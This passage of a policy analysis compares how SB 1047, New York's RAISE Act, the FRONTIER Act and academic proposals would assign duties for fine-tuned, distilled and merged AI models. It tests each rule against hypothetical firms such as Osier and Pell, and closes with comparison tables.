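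The final text partly addresses this. Osier needed a way to shut down derivatives only if it controlled them, and it had to report safety incidents only for those derivatives and for Larch itself. It had to take reasonable care, which a court would judge partly by comparing its precautions with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A firm that did enough fine-tuning took over as developer.

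The rest of the objection is still valid. If a cheap fine-tune could foreseeably turn Larch into a competent weapons adviser, and no safeguard would keep working once the weights were downloaded, Osier could not lawfully have published them. A supporter of the bill would reply that nobody should publish such a model. The disagreement is then about how much a developer can foresee. OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss to be dangerous, which suggests that a developer can anticipate the obvious cases, though not every later merge.

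### New York's distillation clause

Unlike SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act mentioned distillation. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, whatever it cost to make. The version the Senate passed in June kept this rule only for distilled models whose final training run cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

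At $2 per GPU-hour, Larch Mini's training would cost about $11 million, so the June text would have covered it even though its compute is far below 10^26 operations. Osier might have argued that Mini's capabilities were not similar to those of its teacher, Larch 1.2, since Mini scored 45 at hacking and the teacher scored 52.

An outsider who spent the same $11 million distilling Larch would also have made a frontier model, but would have had no duties, because those fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause would therefore have imposed duties on a large company that kept a powerful teacher model private and sold its student, but not on anyone else. The fine-tuning in the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, which nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics test, cost about $14 in GPU time at this price.

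Another useful provision in the June text required a developer's testing procedure to address whether people could modify the model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. Osier would have had to account for fine-tunes like Pell's and agents like Wick's before releasing Larch.

Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced the cost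 thresholds with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue and removed the distillation clause. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also omits the list of modifications that testing had to consider.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer closely follow those in SB 53, so Mini will fall outside it and Pell will have no duties under it. The uncertainty over Burr's inherited compute will also be the same in both states.

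New York will have more power than California to fix such problems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that California relies on recommendations to its legislature, while New York's regulator can make rules directly. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services could, for example, define "substantially modified" or require additional reports. The office probably could not restore coverage of distilled models, because the statute defines a frontier model by its compute (inferred).

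### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

A rule could instead put duties on Pell. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams and colleagues look for a way to do this without burdening everyone who alters a model. A blanket rule would be unrealistic because the hosting site Hugging Face reportedly held more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure and hard to game, and does not cover too many people. Each candidate they consider fails at least one of these tests. The last two columns of the table apply the main candidates to Pell's biology fine-tune.

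| Criterion | Weakness, according to Williams and colleagues | Known before training? | Would it cover Pell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer | Poor guide to risk | Yes | No |
| Compute used for the modification | Misses cheap changes; a firm can stop just below the line | Yes | Depends on the line |
| Amount of data | Misses small datasets and changes other than fine-tuning | Yes | Depends on the line |
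| Type of data, such as material on weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary biology | Yes | Probably |
| Changes to safety features | Does not show how far the change goes | Usually | Only if Pell altered them |
| Gain in capability | Requires an evaluation after the modification | No | Yes, if the gain is large enough |

The criterion that most closely tracks danger cannot be applied in advance, so Williams and colleagues combine several criteria. They propose starting with voluntary guidance, then requiring original developers to consider likely modifications when they assess their models. They would regulate modifiers directly only if harm from modified models continued.

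A modifier would then have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. A modifier that met these conditions would register with a regulator and show either that its changes had not made the risk unacceptable or that it had taken adequate precautions.

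For compute, they suggest that the cutoff could start at 10% of the threshold at which the original developer becomes subject to regulation. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the cutoff would be 10^24, and Pell's biology fine-tune used 2.4 times that. Under California's threshold the cutoff would be 10^25, and the biology fine-tune would fall well below it. Pell's first fine-tune, on software flaws, used too little compute to reach either cutoff. But if Osier had warned users that such training could make Larch dangerous, Pell would have had reason to expect a problem.

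This design is the most promising for Pell's case because it depends on things a modifier can know before training starts. One weakness, which Williams and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that the modifier must judge its own work. A firm that reads no warnings and runs no tests has less reason to suspect anything than a careful one. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable firm would have known.

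The duties on original developers would be less effective for open models, which Osier cannot control once someone downloads them. Strict duties might also lead Osier to forbid all modifications.

Aviation has a similar division of labour. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the original design. Minor changes face lighter requirements. European food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and whom they sold it to, and Williams and colleagues suggest that people who modify models might keep similar records. If a model had passed through three firms, these records would let the third find out what the first two had done.

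### Regulating the company

Many of the difficulties in SB 53 and the EU guidelines come from having to decide whether a changed model is a new one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes avoiding this question by regulating large developers as companies. In its sample wording, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

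Such a company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Between these disclosures, it might also have to report any major decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether it described the result as a new model, an update or a new agent. Anthropic's Risk Reports already work partly this way.

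If Osier spent enough to qualify, this rule would cover Larch 1.1, Larch Mini, its own agent, its internal checkpoints and any model it shelved. The four updates of 20% would appear in the next report even if Osier had thought each one trivial. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a major capability, but a mistake would no longer exempt the model from the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions about how to count compute toward a threshold, such as whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic data. States may answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another. To show that compute can be a poor measure of capability, they cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which was probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

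One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This reply is persuasive for subsidiaries but does not address independent firms. At $2 per GPU-hour, Sedge's training run would cost about $170 million and Burr's about $37 million, so neither would come near $1 billion on those runs alone.

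The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would not be enough in that case, and say they "do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risks. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can concentrate on a few large companies because pre-training needs resources that are easy to track, but that there is growing evidence that progress no longer depends on pre-training alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the same trend to argue for their own proposal, since it makes training compute a worse guide to what a model can do. The trend can support both arguments, because it also makes Osier's size a worse guide to where the next dangerous model will come from.

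A federal bill from July 2026 combines the two approaches. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and any "other substantial modification". According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a developer's further duties depend on its revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, and must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. "Very large" developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed verification organisation. The bill would deal with a company like Osier more thoroughly than SB 53 does, but it would still not cover Pell.

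### Triggers based on measured capability

The most direct rule would apply to any model that can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, regardless of who made it or how. But someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to test. Pell would know of no duties under the rule until it ran tests and found a danger, and then it would have many.

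An early draft of SB 1047, before the California Legislature in April 2024, tried to get around this. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The draft required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, including any that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A developer could rule them out if it expected the model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked them, and to be no more capable in general. If it could not rule them out, it had to take precautions during training and test the finished model.

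The draft thus put an easy comparison before the more demanding tests. It also protected developers who made an honest mistake, as long as they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied. But developers did not have to make this decision for derivatives, so Pell would not have had to make one. A comparison of general benchmarks might also have missed a narrow gain in virology. The final bill dropped the performance test and kept fixed amounts of compute and money.

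For derivatives, a workable version would need a warning sign that the modifier can see in advance, such as the subject of its training data, the removal of safeguards or an alert from the original developer. The warning sign would lead to a short screening test, and only a worrying result would require a full assessment. Pell would not have to design its own test. Williams and colleagues suggest that original developers provide or recommend benchmarks for modified models, and Osier could publish the hacking tests it had used on Larch. Osier would have to be more careful with biology tests, because detailed questions and answers might help people who want to cause harm. A government institute could run those tests instead.

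The US government may already be deciding which models the largest developers can release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers cannot tell beforehand which updates will be blocked, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats similar models alike. A published capability threshold would at least let outsiders check this.

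### Cost, checking and divided work

SB 1047 would have cost Pell nothing directly, though Pell might have found fewer open models to work with. Company-based rules would impose no obligations on Pell. The proposal by Williams and colleagues would require registration and a written argument about risk, which a firm with a $4 million training budget could probably afford but a hobbyist could not. A trigger based only on capability would be the most expensive for small firms, because they would have to test even harmless models to be sure they were harmless.

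Outsiders can check a company's revenue most easily, since it appears in audited accounts. Spending on AI research is somewhat harder to verify, because a company has to decide which projects count. Compute is harder still. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a threshold if allowed to leave out discarded branches of training or count only the final run. It recommends counting the teacher models used in distillation but excluding open resources. If that exclusion covers published weights, Burr would not have to count Sedge's work. Capability is difficult to check unless the weights are public, in which case anyone with the skill can easily repeat the test.

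A capability trigger works best when several firms split the training, because a model's capabilities don't depend on how many firms trained it. SB 1047 dealt with split training by keeping the first developer responsible, provided that developer had crossed the threshold. Both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act also define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. A regulator could therefore treat Sedge and Burr as one developer if they had planned to split the training, but not if Burr simply found Sedge's model online.

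| Design | Who answers for Pell's biology fine-tune? | Cost for a small modifier | Easiest thing to check | What happens if firms divide the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Osier, mainly through testing before release | None directly | Yearly audit by a third party | First developer stays answerable if its model was covered |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Osier, through testing before release | None | Published safety protocol | A small firm that distils a frontier model has no duties |
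| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | None | Revenue | Same uncertainty as under SB 53 |
| Williams and colleagues | Osier, and Pell if it had reason to expect danger | Registration and a case about risk | Whether Pell registered | Each firm answers for its own change, if the original model was regulated |
| Company-based (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Nobody | None | Company spending | Subsidiaries count together; independent firms do not |
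| Capability trigger | Pell, once someone has tested the model | Possibly high | Test results, if the weights are public | No effect on whether the rule applies |

Company-based rules and the proposal by Williams and colleagues complement each other well, because the first covers everything Osier makes and the second covers the riskiest derivatives that outsiders make from it. Neither covers a merge by anonymous developers. The site that hosts the files is the only other party a regulator could easily reach, and Williams and colleagues leave open whether such sites should have duties. A modest duty would be to require uploaders to name the models they started from. That would not show whether a merge was dangerous, but if Osier later found a serious problem in Larch 1.0, the site could list the declared descendants that might share it.
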